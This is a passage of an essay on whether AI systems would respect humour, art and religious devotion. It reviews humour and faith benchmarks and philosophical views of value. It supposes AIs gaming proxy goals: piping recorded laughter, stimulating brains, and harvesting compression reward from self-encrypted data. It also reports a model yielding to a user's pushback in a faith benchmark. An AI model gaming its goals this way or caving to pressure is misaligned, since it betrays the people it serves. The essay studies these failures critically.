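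*SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest in which 37 teams entered systems that wrote jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese or captions for short animations. The organisers required unusual pairs of words or references to recent news so that systems could not just recite old jokes, and people voted between pairs of entries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with simple prompts, tied for first place in every part of the contest. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that wrote many candidate jokes and chose among them using a model of the audience's preferences. It came first in English and Chinese. Its designers concluded that choosing jokes an audience will like is still hard, even though writing varied candidates is getting easy.

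Axios' *AI asks* (2025) reports research in which GPT-4o beat people at humour in text but not at humour based on images. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Be Funny?* describes a study which found that AI models mostly produced memes of "solid but average quality", and that people made or helped make many of the best ones.

### Explaining and judging jokes

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tested whether models could identify the elements that experts had listed as essential to about 300 cartoon captions, such as a double meaning or a cultural reference. It found that progress in mathematical and scientific reasoning carried over to this task. This makes sense if understanding a joke is partly a matter of reasoning, but a model could explain every caption perfectly without finding any of them funny.

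Models do much worse at choosing the jokes that people prefer. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,947 rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several rude cards. In each round, a player had chosen from ten cards. Each model judged every round twice, with the cards in different orders, and chose the same card as the player 13–18% of the time. Random guessing would score 10%, and always choosing the card with the best record in other games, regardless of the sentence, would score 19%.

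The scores are hard to interpret because each round records only one player's choice, and a second player might not have matched that choice much more often than the models did. More strikingly, pairs of models agreed in 21–45% of rounds. Four of the five models chose jokes about bodies much more often than people did, and all five chose jokes about politics or identity less often. Some of the agreement was unrelated to humour, since several models tended to choose cards in particular positions. DeepSeek's model, for example, chose the third card especially often.

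People also disagree a lot about which jokes are funnier. In *HumorGen*, three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes and were unanimous on only 31.7% of them. If they had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on about 25%. A language model acting as judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs.

*HumorRank* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. When both jokes in a pair were funny, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Two model judges also ranked nine joke-writing systems almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.889, which means 34 of the 36 possible pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. But the judges' agreement is weak evidence of good taste, given how often models agree with each other anyway. In Agrawal and Mamidi's study (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*), an automated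 judge ranked five models exactly by size, while human annotators found no significant overall difference between them.

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of funniness in oogiri, a Japanese game of giving funny answers to a prompt, and found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.27. People's ratings correlated most strongly with how much empathy an answer showed, and the models' with how novel it was, which may be one reason for the gap.

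None of these tests shows whether a model values humour. Developers train models to produce answers that people like, so a model can learn to write jokes whether or not it values humour. A model that judges jokes poorly may still value humour, as the example of the host with the laughing guests shows.

Seeing what an AI did when laughter got in the way of its task would be more informative. For example, an AI planning the day at an office might be able to finish the work sooner by cutting a long tea break over which the staff joke. If it kept the break without being told to, even when it had no approval to gain, that would be some evidence that it respected humour.

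### An AI that maximises laughter

The researchers in North Hollywood added up the loudness of laughter over time, and this total would be a convenient proxy for humour. An AI that maximised it by the easiest means could play recorded laughter through a loudspeaker, without a comedian or an audience.

If the laughter had to come from living people, the AI could tickle them or give them nitrous oxide. A stricter designer might also require that they feel amused, but an electric current can produce that feeling too. In 1998, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported stimulating a small area near the front of a 16-year-old girl's brain while investigating her epilepsy. She smiled at low currents and laughed at higher ones, and she felt amused. When they asked why she was laughing, she credited whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the doctors. If Hurley, Dennett and Adams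 are right that mirth is the reward for catching a mistake, she felt it without having caught one.

The designer could also insist on real jokes. The AI might then keep each person alone in a room and tell them jokes perfectly suited to their taste. The jokes would be funny and the amusement real, but people would no longer make one another laugh.

Even if the AI let people meet, it would favour whatever got the most noise from a crowd. In a workshop paper, Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues analysed 90 stand-up specials and found that personal and bodily material got more laughter than geopolitics, so political satire might be among the first things the AI dropped. It would also disregard an old family joke that makes two sisters laugh once a year. If it respected humour, it would leave them their joke, even though it could easily make them laugh more.

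## Art and beauty

Unlike a joke, which needs somebody to get it, a coral reef might be beautiful even if nobody ever dived there. But beauty is only part of what people value in art. A retired postman may paint watercolours every morning and put them straight into a drawer, because he likes making them. A woman who has never held a brush may sit in front of a Vermeer for an hour. A song that a father writes for his daughter's wedding can mean a great deal to both of them even if it isn't any good. And someone who will never visit Venice may still be glad it exists and give money to stop it sinking.

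Frankena's list of intrinsic goods has separate entries for beauty, aesthetic experience and self-expression, and an AI could protect one of these while neglecting the others. If it supplied flawless paintings on request, people would have more to look at than ever, but fewer of them might learn to paint. If it cared only about beautiful objects, it might preserve the buildings of Venice and remove the people who live there. It would also place little value on Goya's etchings of war, which are great art but horrible to look at.

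### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

Henry Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica*, where he tested the value of beauty by imagining it existing entirely alone. He asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest world they could think of, which he described as one heap of filth. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, even if nobody ever lived in or saw either one.

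If he was right, an AI that wiped out humanity but spared the mountains would have left something of value, and one that covered an uninhabited planet with factories would have destroyed something of value, even if nobody would ever have gone there.

The experiment is meant to exclude any viewer, but people imagine a world by picturing it, which puts a viewer back in. Another problem is that filth disgusts us largely because it carries disease, and a species that feeds on dung would presumably rank the two worlds differently. Even Moore, later in the same book, treated beauty that nobody enjoys as worth very little compared with the enjoyment of beauty, and by the time of his *Ethics* (1912) he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it included some consciousness.

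The comparison of the two worlds seems to support treating unseen beauty as a tie-breaker at most. Many people would pick the beautiful world if nothing else were at stake, but hardly anyone would make a child miserable for an afternoon to bring it about. So an AI that respected what people value about beauty would have to preserve the people who see beautiful things as well as the things themselves.

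### Why people have art

Whether an AI would make art of its own accord depends partly on why humans make it, and researchers disagree about that. The psychologist Steven Pinker compared music to cheesecake, and Hurley, Dennett and Adams similarly compare comedians to confectioners. On this account, art is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes. Human eyes evolved to pick out colours and symmetries and human ears to follow speech, and artists found ways to please both.

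A machine with different faculties might then have different by-products. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies imagines an AI that wants 200 different things. One is a kind of symmetry that people would not recognise, and another is code that uses memory elegantly, a preference that was useful in training and remained afterwards. Such an AI might put a lot of effort into writing compact programs, which is arguably an art, and still find no value in a Vermeer painting.

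Another theory, which goes back to Charles Darwin and was developed by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, is that art began as sexual display, like the decorated bowers that male bowerbirds build. The evidence is mixed. Helen Clegg and colleagues (2011) surveyed 236 visual artists and found that the more successful men had had more sexual partners, but the more successful women had not. Miriam Mosing and colleagues (2015) tested the theory for music on more than 10,000 Swedish twins and found little support for it.

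A bowerbird's bower is good evidence that the bird is healthy because a sick one could not build it. AIs do not court mates, but rival AIs might also want to prove their abilities to one another, and could do so by producing something very hard to produce. It would not have to be beautiful by any standard, and could be the factors of an enormous number.

Art may also have helped groups to bond. Eiluned Pearce, Jacques Launay and Robin Dunbar (2015) followed adults who took weekly evening classes for seven months. Those who sang felt close to their classmates sooner than those who learned crafts or creative writing, but by the end the other classes felt just as close.

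This account gives the least reason to hope for art from machines. Chakrabarti points out in *After Interregnum, Indra's Net* that AIs with similar designs might be able to simulate one another, or might share their source code to avoid conflict. They would have less need for communication as ambiguous as art. A single AI with no equals would have nobody to bond with. Chakrabarti also suggests that a superintelligence might make art anyway, either to show to aliens it expected to meet or because it had a drive to create things for no particular reason. Both are possible, but nothing in the accounts of human art makes them likely.

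### Beauty as a short description

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a theory that depends much less on human history. He argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that people find things interesting when they learn to describe them more briefly. Any mind that learns could in principle find things interesting for the same reason.

Suppose someone looks at a mosaic of 1,000 tiles, each black or white. At first they see no pattern, so they need 1,000 bits to remember it, one for each tile. Then they notice that the same ten tiles repeat throughout. Now they need only 10 bits for those tiles and perhaps 40 for the instruction to repeat them, which saves 950 bits.

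| Mosaic | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after study | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Ten tiles, repeated 100 times | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

In Schmidhuber's terms, the fewer bits an observer needs to describe a thing, the more beautiful it is to that observer. Its interest is the rate at which that number, *C*, is falling, or −d*C*/d*t*. The repeating mosaic is fascinating when the observer discovers the repetition. The next day it still takes only 50 bits, so it is as beautiful as before, but it has become dull because the number is no longer falling. The white mosaic and the coin tosses are always dull because their descriptions never get shorter.

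Schmidhuber applies this to choosing a song. People want a song whose pattern they can't yet predict but soon will, rather than one they have just heard ten times or one so strange that it sounds like noise. Which songs fit depends on the listener, so people who have studied Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than those who haven't. On this view, scientists and artists do much the same thing, and the main difference is that physicists can write down the regularities they find. Newton's law of gravity shortened the description of every recorded fall of an apple, and a painting can shorten a viewer's description of familiar things by connecting them in a new way.

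The theory explains boredom and curiosity well but is weaker on beauty. It seems to imply that a blank wall is more beautiful than a cathedral. Schmidhuber partly avoids this by comparing only things the observer considers comparable, such as one face with another. He says that a face close to the average is more beautiful because it takes fewer bits to encode. But a study he cites, by David Perrett and colleagues (1994), found that attractive faces became more attractive when the researchers exaggerated their differences from the average.

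He also excludes the beauty that a song gets from memories of a first kiss, since his theory is only about the rewards of learning. That limit is reasonable, but an AI built on the theory would have no reason to value the father's wedding song, which is probably very easy to predict.

What an AI found interesting would depend on what it already knew. If it could predict Vermeer's every habit, his paintings would be as dull to it as the white mosaic. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that what helps a person learn may not help an artificial system, because their designs and knowledge are so different. They also raise the possibility that all general intelligences will eventually agree about what is interesting.

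### Scrambled data

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit (The New Atlantis, 2009). In the questions afterwards, Yudkowsky objected that a machine built to maximise compression progress would have a much better way to do so than art or science. It could build a device that encrypts very regular data with a secret key, look at the encrypted data, and then look at the key.

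For example, the device might encrypt a million 1s with a random 256-bit key that it generates internally. Without the key, the result looks like a million coin tosses, and the machine needs a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the machine can store the result as "a million 1s, scrambled with this key", which takes fewer than 1,000 bits if it already has the scrambling method stored. This saves over 999,000 bits, more than a thousand times as many as the viewer of the mosaic saved. The machine can repeat this with new keys for as long as it has energy.

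Everything the machine learns in this way is true but worthless. The measure scores an encryption key and a law of nature only by the number of bits each saves, and keys are much easier to obtain.

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argues against the idea that a simple design of this sort could give a machine good aims. Schmidhuber had chosen examples that score well on his measure, such as physics and music. Yudkowsky asks what would score *best*, a question people seldom ask about a proposal they like. Schmidhuber co-edited the volume in which the paper appeared. A longer version is titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*.

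The 2008 paper contains part of a possible reply. It explains that a machine built only to seek surprise would keep watching a screen of white noise, while one built to seek compression progress would stop because the noise never becomes predictable. The second machine would also turn away from anything that took too much computation to work out. But the scrambled data do become predictable, and with the key this takes very little computation.

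A more promising reply starts from a distinction in Herrmann and Schmidhuber. Some objects contain patterns that let an observer compress only the object itself. Others shorten the observer's description of everything it has already seen, as the law of gravity did. Schmidhuber could say that only the second kind of progress should count, and that a scrambled string of 1s doesn't help the machine describe anything else in the world. But the machine can look at the scrambled data first and keep them in its memory. When the key arrives later, it is a new object that greatly shortens the description of what the machine has already seen, so it counts as the second kind of progress.

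Excluding data that the machine had arranged for itself would also rule out experiments and paintings. A rule that excluded only pointless arrangements would work, but whoever wrote it would already need to know which arrangements were pointless.

Schmidhuber's best reply is probably that he never meant curiosity to be the machine's only aim. His paper recommends it mainly for agents that seldom receive external rewards, on the grounds that understanding the past better will help them earn more of those rewards later. An agent with a job to do would lose rewards if it spent all its time satisfying its curiosity. This defends curiosity as a means to other aims, but such an agent would make art only if art helped with its job or if somebody had included art among its aims.

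Schmidhuber doesn't seem to have expected any design to guarantee a good outcome. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that attempts to ensure that all AIs are friendly seem doomed, since many users will give them conflicting goals. As for which values are good, he says, "The survivors will define this in hindsight". That may be a fair prediction of what the survivors will believe, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to agree with them.

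### Whether AI-assisted work becomes more alike

Companies use people's approval to train their systems and do not train them to maximise bits saved. Researchers have begun to study what happens to art and writing when many people rely on the same few systems.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write stories of about eight sentences, and let some of them see story ideas from GPT-4. Other people rated the stories by writers who could see up to five ideas about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, a measure that included whether a publisher could develop the story. But the stories written with AI ideas were roughly a tenth more similar to one another than those written without.

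Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found a larger effect when they reanalysed earlier brainstorming experiments. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. People working without ChatGPT all had distinct ideas, but only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, and nine people separately called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures. AI suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. When the Indian participants wrote about a favourite food or festival, the AI tended to suggest pizza or Christmas.

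Switching to a different company's model may not help much. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly every answer was a version of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee (2024) analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website. Artists who started using image generators produced about 25% more work over time, and each view of a work became about 50% more likely to earn a "favourite". On average, the subjects and look of the images became less novel. But the most novel subjects became more novel, so a few artists apparently used the generators to reach ideas they would not otherwise have had.

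An experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) gives clearer evidence of the opposite effect. Over 800 people from more than 40 countries suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples, some from earlier participants and some from ChatGPT. Seeing many AI examples did not make individual ideas more creative, but it made the group's ideas more varied. One possible reason is that these participants saw the AI's ideas mixed into a changing collection and then had to think of their own, whereas people in the brainstorming experiments could use ChatGPT's ideas directly. The effect of AI on variety seems to depend heavily on how people use it.

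### Viewer approval as a proxy

In the website study, a close proxy for viewer approval rose while average novelty fell. To see how this could happen, suppose that 100 painters each want the highest score they can get, and that viewers give a stormy lighthouse 8 out of 10 and any other subject 7. Every painter then paints a stormy lighthouse. Each picture scores well, but none of the viewers would have asked for an exhibition of 100 lighthouses.

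This proxy doesn't measure variety because viewers score one picture at a time. A designer could ask them to score the whole exhibition, so that repeated lighthouses would lower the score. That would still not protect the postman, who has no viewers, or an unpopular painter whose work people will admire in fifty years.

However, none of the studies shows that pursuing approval caused the sameness. If a thousand people ask the same assistant for a story idea, their stories will probably be alike whatever the developers trained it to do. Most of the experiments were also short, and most used models that are now old.

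The studies provide even less evidence about a rogue AI. The people in them chose to use the tools and could stop, and developers can retrain a model that suggests pizza too often. A rogue AI might not care about viewers' approval, and then it would have no reason to make even the pictures of lighthouses. The studies are better evidence about a milder danger, in which AI systems remain under human control and people gradually get more of what they like at first glance.

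### Art made by AIs for AIs

Arend Hintze and colleagues (2025) let two AI systems respond to each other without people. One made a picture, the other described it in words, and the first made a new picture from the description. This continued for 100 rounds. Across 700 runs from varied starting points, the pictures kept drifting towards about a dozen subjects, including grand interiors, cities at night and stormy lighthouses. The researchers called the result "visual elevator music".

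The experiment is not a fair test of the art future AIs might make. It resembled a game of Chinese whispers, in which neither system was trying to please the other or had any stake in the pictures. A harder case would be AIs that make things with great care, while other AIs seek those things out and argue about them for centuries.

Chakrabarti suggests that art might be what makes a world without people worth having, since a universe of nothing but industry and computation seems worthless. Whether art would be enough depends on which of its goods the AIs had. Like the games that AIs might play among themselves, difficult works of art could count as achievements on Hurka's view even if nobody enjoyed them. The good of contemplation, however, seems to require enjoyment. A camera pointed at a Vermeer does not enjoy it, and a system that only classified and stored pictures might not either. Self-expression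 requires somebody with something to express. If the AIs had no experiences, their galleries would have about as much value as Moore's beautiful world with nobody in it, which he came to think had no value.

If AIs did have experiences, there seems to be no good reason to dismiss their art because people could not perceive or understand it. Few people can follow a proof in advanced geometry, but mathematicians are not wrong to find some proofs beautiful.

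As with games, this art would not make up for what people had lost. Chakrabarti imagines that superintelligences might recreate the humans who made them, much as people visit museums. If they kept the art but did not recreate the people, they could preserve every Vermeer and perhaps take real pleasure in them. They might also have a recording of the song the father wrote for his daughter's wedding, and some of them might like the tune, but the daughter he wrote it for would not be there to hear it.

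## Religious devotion

Religious devotion is love, reverence or service directed at God, or at something else a person holds sacred, such as a river, an ancestor or a scripture. People who pray are addressing someone in particular. A devoted person cares about God or the river, not the feeling that devotion brings.

A devout person may not feel God's presence. In private letters published in 2007, ten years after her death, Mother Teresa described almost fifty years in which she hardly ever felt it, though she went on praying.

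People can also have belief, ritual or religious company without devotion. The Epistle of James says that even the demons believe in God, and shudder. An actor playing a priest can perform a ritual perfectly without meaning it. A widower may go to church every Sunday for the choir and the coffee afterwards. He has found something good, but if a bowling club would suit him just as well, he values the company.

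### Frankena's reason for leaving it out

Frankena left communion with God off his list of intrinsic values because he thought "knowledge" and "love" already covered it. This is defensible as a classification. If God exists, knowing and loving God is presumably a very good case of knowing and loving, and a list of kinds of value does not need an entry for every case.

But devotion seems to contain something that neither heading covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the entry that includes love as "mutual affection, love, friendship, cooperation", which suggests people on roughly equal terms. Worshippers kneel, obey and make vows, which few of them would want to do for a friend.

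Also, Frankena's headings cover religious devotion only if God exists. If there is no God, nobody has ever known God or been loved by God in return, so a lifetime of prayer has no value under either heading. Perhaps that is right, but many people who reject religion still find something admirable in such a life, and the list has no heading for what they admire.

The gap would matter more if an AI used the list as its goals. An AI told to provide knowledge and love, but told nothing about God, might give a bishop information and friends while neglecting his religious devotion. Finnis's list avoids this problem because it includes religion separately.

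### A value whose object may not exist

Most people in the world consider religion important. In the median country Gallup surveyed in 2024, 83% of people said religion was an important part of their daily life. In the United States the share fell from 66% in 2015 to 49% in 2025. In 2018, the Pew Research Center found that the share of people who consider religion *very* important ranged from 98% in Ethiopia to 3% in China.

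These figures do not show how many people value devotion for its own sake, since the widower could truthfully answer yes. In Schwartz's surveys, tradition, the type of value that includes being devout, came ninth out of ten. That doesn't necessarily contradict the figures, because something can matter every day to most people and still rank below kindness to their families.

Religious devotion differs from the other values in this report because people disagree about whether its object exists. People who dislike chess still agree that chess exists. But while billions of people think God is the most important thing there is, many others think there is no God, and believers disagree about what God is like.

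Suppose a woman writes every week to a brother who emigrated, not knowing that he died years ago. Her letters are as loving as they would be if he were reading them, but she lacks the relationship she wants, as she would say herself. Many believers likewise think their devotion would lack something they want if there were no God to receive it. Saint Paul told the Corinthians that if Christ had not risen, their faith was futile.

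An AI cannot easily find out whether prayers are heard, but it can make sure that people are able to pray. This makes respecting devotion a more practical aim for an AI than sharing it. To share devotion, an AI would have to hold something sacred itself, and human worshippers might not recognise it as sacred.

### How an AI could fail to respect devotion

An AI that took people's land, time or lives for other purposes would end their worship as well as their play. Devotion is especially easy to damage this way because its places and times are not interchangeable. If an AI diverted the Ganges to cool its computers and dug a similar river elsewhere, Hindus would not regard the new river as a replacement. If a Muslim has to work during the Friday congregational prayer, a free hour on Tuesday does little to make up for it.

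An AI that tried to satisfy people's preferences overall would not reliably protect worshippers, because its decision would depend on how many people wanted to see them harmed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) criticises the view that the right act is whatever best satisfies people's preferences overall, which he finds in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He asks why, on this view, one should not feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators want to watch.

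A second danger is an AI that treats faith as an error. Suppose its proxy goal is to reduce the number of false beliefs people hold, and it is confident that there is no God. It would have a reason to argue every believer out of their religion, using whatever it knew about each one's doubts. An AI equally confident in one religion might do the same to atheists and followers of other religions. An AI can respectfully tell someone what it thinks when they ask, but a campaign to change their beliefs fails to respect them, particularly if the AI argues so much better than they do that they have no real chance to resist.

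An AI that maximised the feeling of God's presence could also supply an empty substitute for devotion, by producing the feeling directly in the brain. Mother Teresa might have welcomed this relief from her sense of God's absence, but only as long as she thought it came from God. Tasioulas argues more generally that well-being consists largely in successful engagement with worthwhile pursuits, whereas a government could produce pleasure in passive citizens by putting a drug in the water. He mentions religion, along with art, friendship and play, as something that might replace work in people's lives, but on his account it could do this only if people took an active part in it.

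A simulated deity would be a more elaborate substitute. In 2024 a chapel in Lucerne put an AI Jesus on a screen in its confessional for about two months as an experiment. About two-thirds of the roughly 230 visitors who left feedback described a spiritual experience. A visitor who knows the figure is a program can still use it to think about God, much as people use a painting. It becomes a substitute if the visitor is devoted to the program instead of God.

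Machines could also take over the praying. Jewish public prayer requires ten people, and the rabbi Zvi Hirsch Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, considered whether a golem, an artificial man, could be one of them. He concluded that it could not, because Rabbi Zeira turns such a creature back into dust in the Talmud, and Ashkenazi reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed it if it could have counted. But Tibetan Buddhists have long used wind and water to turn wheels full of written mantras, and some now use electric motors. An AI would therefore have to learn from each tradition what its prayers require, rather than assume that every mechanical prayer is empty.

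### What religious bodies ask of AI

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place. It warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can at least seem to speak, while the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot. It adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, since humans made it. An unbeliever can accept part of this argument, because even if no religion is true, a person who wants to worship the maker of the universe does not get what they want from a company's product.

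Pope Leo XIV followed the note with an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), its subject is the safeguarding of the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a letter about workers and industry. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the encyclical warns that AI could erode human judgement, deepen inequality and make war easier. People of any religion or none could share those concerns.

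Much the same is true of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican launched in 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders followed in Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy, and an AI could satisfy all of them without understanding why people pray.

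Some newer requests are more specific to religion. Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, gave the keynote at an AI ethics summit in Athens in May 2026. He called for AI to portray faith traditions accurately, honestly and respectfully, according to Brigham Young University, which belongs to his church. Slides from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) list things AI could do, including protecting religious freedom, supporting people in their religious identity and connecting them to their communities.

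Supporting a person's religious identity can conflict with protecting their freedom. If a man asks an AI how to leave his church, supporting his identity might mean talking him out of it, while protecting his freedom would mean helping him go. Respect for devotion seems to require helping him. Vows and worship matter partly because people give them freely, so an AI that made leaving difficult would be protecting attendance rather than devotion.

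### How current models treat religion

Researchers have begun to test how chatbots handle faith. Most of these tests come from people with a religious interest in the results, which is a reason to examine the scoring methods closely.

The simplest test is whether a model mentions religion at all. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tests 27 models on 150 everyday questions about subjects such as grief, forgiveness and honesty. An answer gets full marks if it mentions a faith, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious figure such as a priest or an imam. Axios reports that 1,125 American adults surveyed expected religion to appear in 45–59% of answers, depending on the topic. The models mentioned it in 5–16%. They often suggested talking to a parent, friend or therapist, but not to a rabbi or an imam.

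According to Deseret News (2026), the researchers come from four religiously affiliated universities: Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). They also found that models' advice about conversion favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Baha'i faith, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism, so the models are not simply hostile to religion. The gap in mentions is large, but it does not show that the answers were worse, since a grieving person who already has a priest may not need a chatbot to suggest one.

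The Flourishing AI Benchmark tries to measure quality. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about seven parts of a good life, including faith and spirituality. Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, directed the research and employs several of the researchers. The paper lists no other funder.

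A model's faith score combines its accuracy on factual questions about religion, the quality of its answers to spiritual questions, and how well its answers on other subjects handle faith when it comes up. The benchmark multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a low score on any one lowers the result. OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25, which gave it a faith score of about 43, the highest of any model. The average faith score was 35, the lowest average for any of the benchmark's seven parts, compared with 81 for finances.

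Language models scored the open answers against a list of questions, each worth points. An answer about faith earned points for being persuasive and for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with faith. An AI that answered a doubter's question carefully and left the decision to her would lose those points, though it might respect devotion better than one that urged her to act on faith.

Hilliard and colleagues took five of the seven parts, and the idea of adding financial stability, from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who considered religious community a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. They added faith partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, suggesting that people with an active church life do better in other respects. This is an argument for faith as a means. They also say that communion with God is often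 central to what religious people mean by flourishing, a reason that fits better with valuing faith for its own sake.

In the later version of Gloo's test, faith scores depended heavily on the standard used to judge the answers. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in December 2025 on a revised set of 807 questions. The models averaged 79 for faith when judged by general standards and 48 when judged by Christian ones. Because the questions had changed, we can't tell whether models had improved on the earlier 35. One typical answer recommended forgiving a friend because it would help the user heal. It did badly by the Christian standard, which favoured an answer that cited Ephesians and suggested prayer. Skytland and colleagues conclude that models default to a secular outlook that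 prioritises autonomy and well-being. That seems right, but any standard that rewards Christian reasons will mark down answers that give none, including some that people of other faiths, such as Hindus, might have liked.

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models respect devotion as believers understand it. Kadous works at the Islamic Alliance for Safe Ethical Responsible AI. The test covers Sunni Islam, Judaism, Buddhism, Taoism, three branches of Christianity and, for comparison, secular philosophy. In each of 555 scenarios, a user asks for advice on a real decision and, after the model answers, argues for the answer they wanted. Two language models score the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would say).

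When five models were not told the user's faith, their advice for Catholics and Sunni Muslims averaged −0.03 after the user pushed back. A single line identifying the user as a practising believer raised this to +0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to +0.71. The models apparently contain a good deal of information about how to advise believers but do not detect when a user is one. Even with the single line, the models partly backed down from about one in six of their initially correct answers when the user objected.

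In one scenario, a new employee has a weekly client call that clashes with Friday prayer. He has decided to pray alone at his desk and wants help making that work. One model correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a separate obligation, then told him that only he could decide whether missing it was acceptable. Both judges gave the answer a negative score. In another scenario, a user who has betrayed a friend wants to feel forgiven without confessing. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted at first but gave in when pressed, and described moving on without a confession as "just landing the plane".

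The second answer looks like a failure, because it treats guilt as something to get rid of when the user's tradition treats it as a reason to make peace with the friend. The first is harder to judge. Kadous and colleagues measure advice against the tradition's texts, not the user's own version of the faith. By that standard, the model turned a duty into an option. But it stated the duty accurately and left the man free to follow it, which is much of what respect for devotion requires. No human raters scored the conversations, so it is unclear how many believers would agree with the judges.

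### Whether devotion would survive if people knew more

Developers who wanted an AI to treat religion fairly would have to decide whose view of religion it should use. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is an attempt to avoid this choice. Suppose a man wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense he wants box A, but he would pick box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want the man's volition.

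Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up alongside everyone else. It would then act on the wishes these improved people shared and do nothing where they disagreed. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one, so that a minority's strong, clear wish could defeat a majority's weak, muddled one. He has since recommended that the first very capable AI attempt something much more limited.

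If God exists, people who knew more would presumably know this, and devotion would survive, though perhaps in a form that followers of present religions would not recognise. If God does not exist and they knew that, much devotion would end, just as the woman would stop posting letters to her dead brother. Some of it might turn into something else, since plenty of atheists love evensong and a person can feel grateful to be alive without thinking anybody arranged it.

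A third possibility is that no amount of information settles the question. The AI would still need an estimate. If it put the probability of God's existence at 3%, the simplest way of giving people its knowledge would also give them that estimate, and the result would reflect the AI's opinion more than anything people had learned.

Believers can object that the procedure rests on a mistaken view of how people come to know God. In *Perceiving God* (1991), the philosopher William Alston argued that experience of God can justify beliefs about God, much as sight justifies beliefs about tables. Many traditions also teach that such knowledge comes through prayer, obedience or grace. If they are right, a simulated person who has read everything and thinks a thousand times faster might know less about God than an illiterate nun.

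Non-believers can reasonably answer that most believers want their faith to be true and would not choose to be deceived, as Paul's remark to the Corinthians suggests. Someone who would rather not find out whether her brother is alive is acting more from self-protection than from love. And if religious experience is evidence, an AI that knew more should be able to weigh it with all the other evidence.

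Both sides have a point, and they may disagree partly about what sort of question the existence of God is. Tasioulas contrasts medical diagnosis, where accuracy may be all that matters, with criminal sentencing, where people have reason to want a fellow citizen as judge even if a machine would be more accurate. A non-believer can treat the existence of God like a medical diagnosis. For a believer, each person has to come to faith or lose it for herself, so an AI that worked out the result in advance and acted on it would deprive her of that even if it was right.

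In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gives a reason why both sides might accept extrapolation anyway. He imagines a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association, each sure that people who knew more and thought more clearly would adopt his or her view. Both can therefore agree to let the extrapolation decide. This might prevent a fight over the AI's aims, but the agreement depends on both expecting to win, and the loser would have good reason to suspect the programmers when the result came out.

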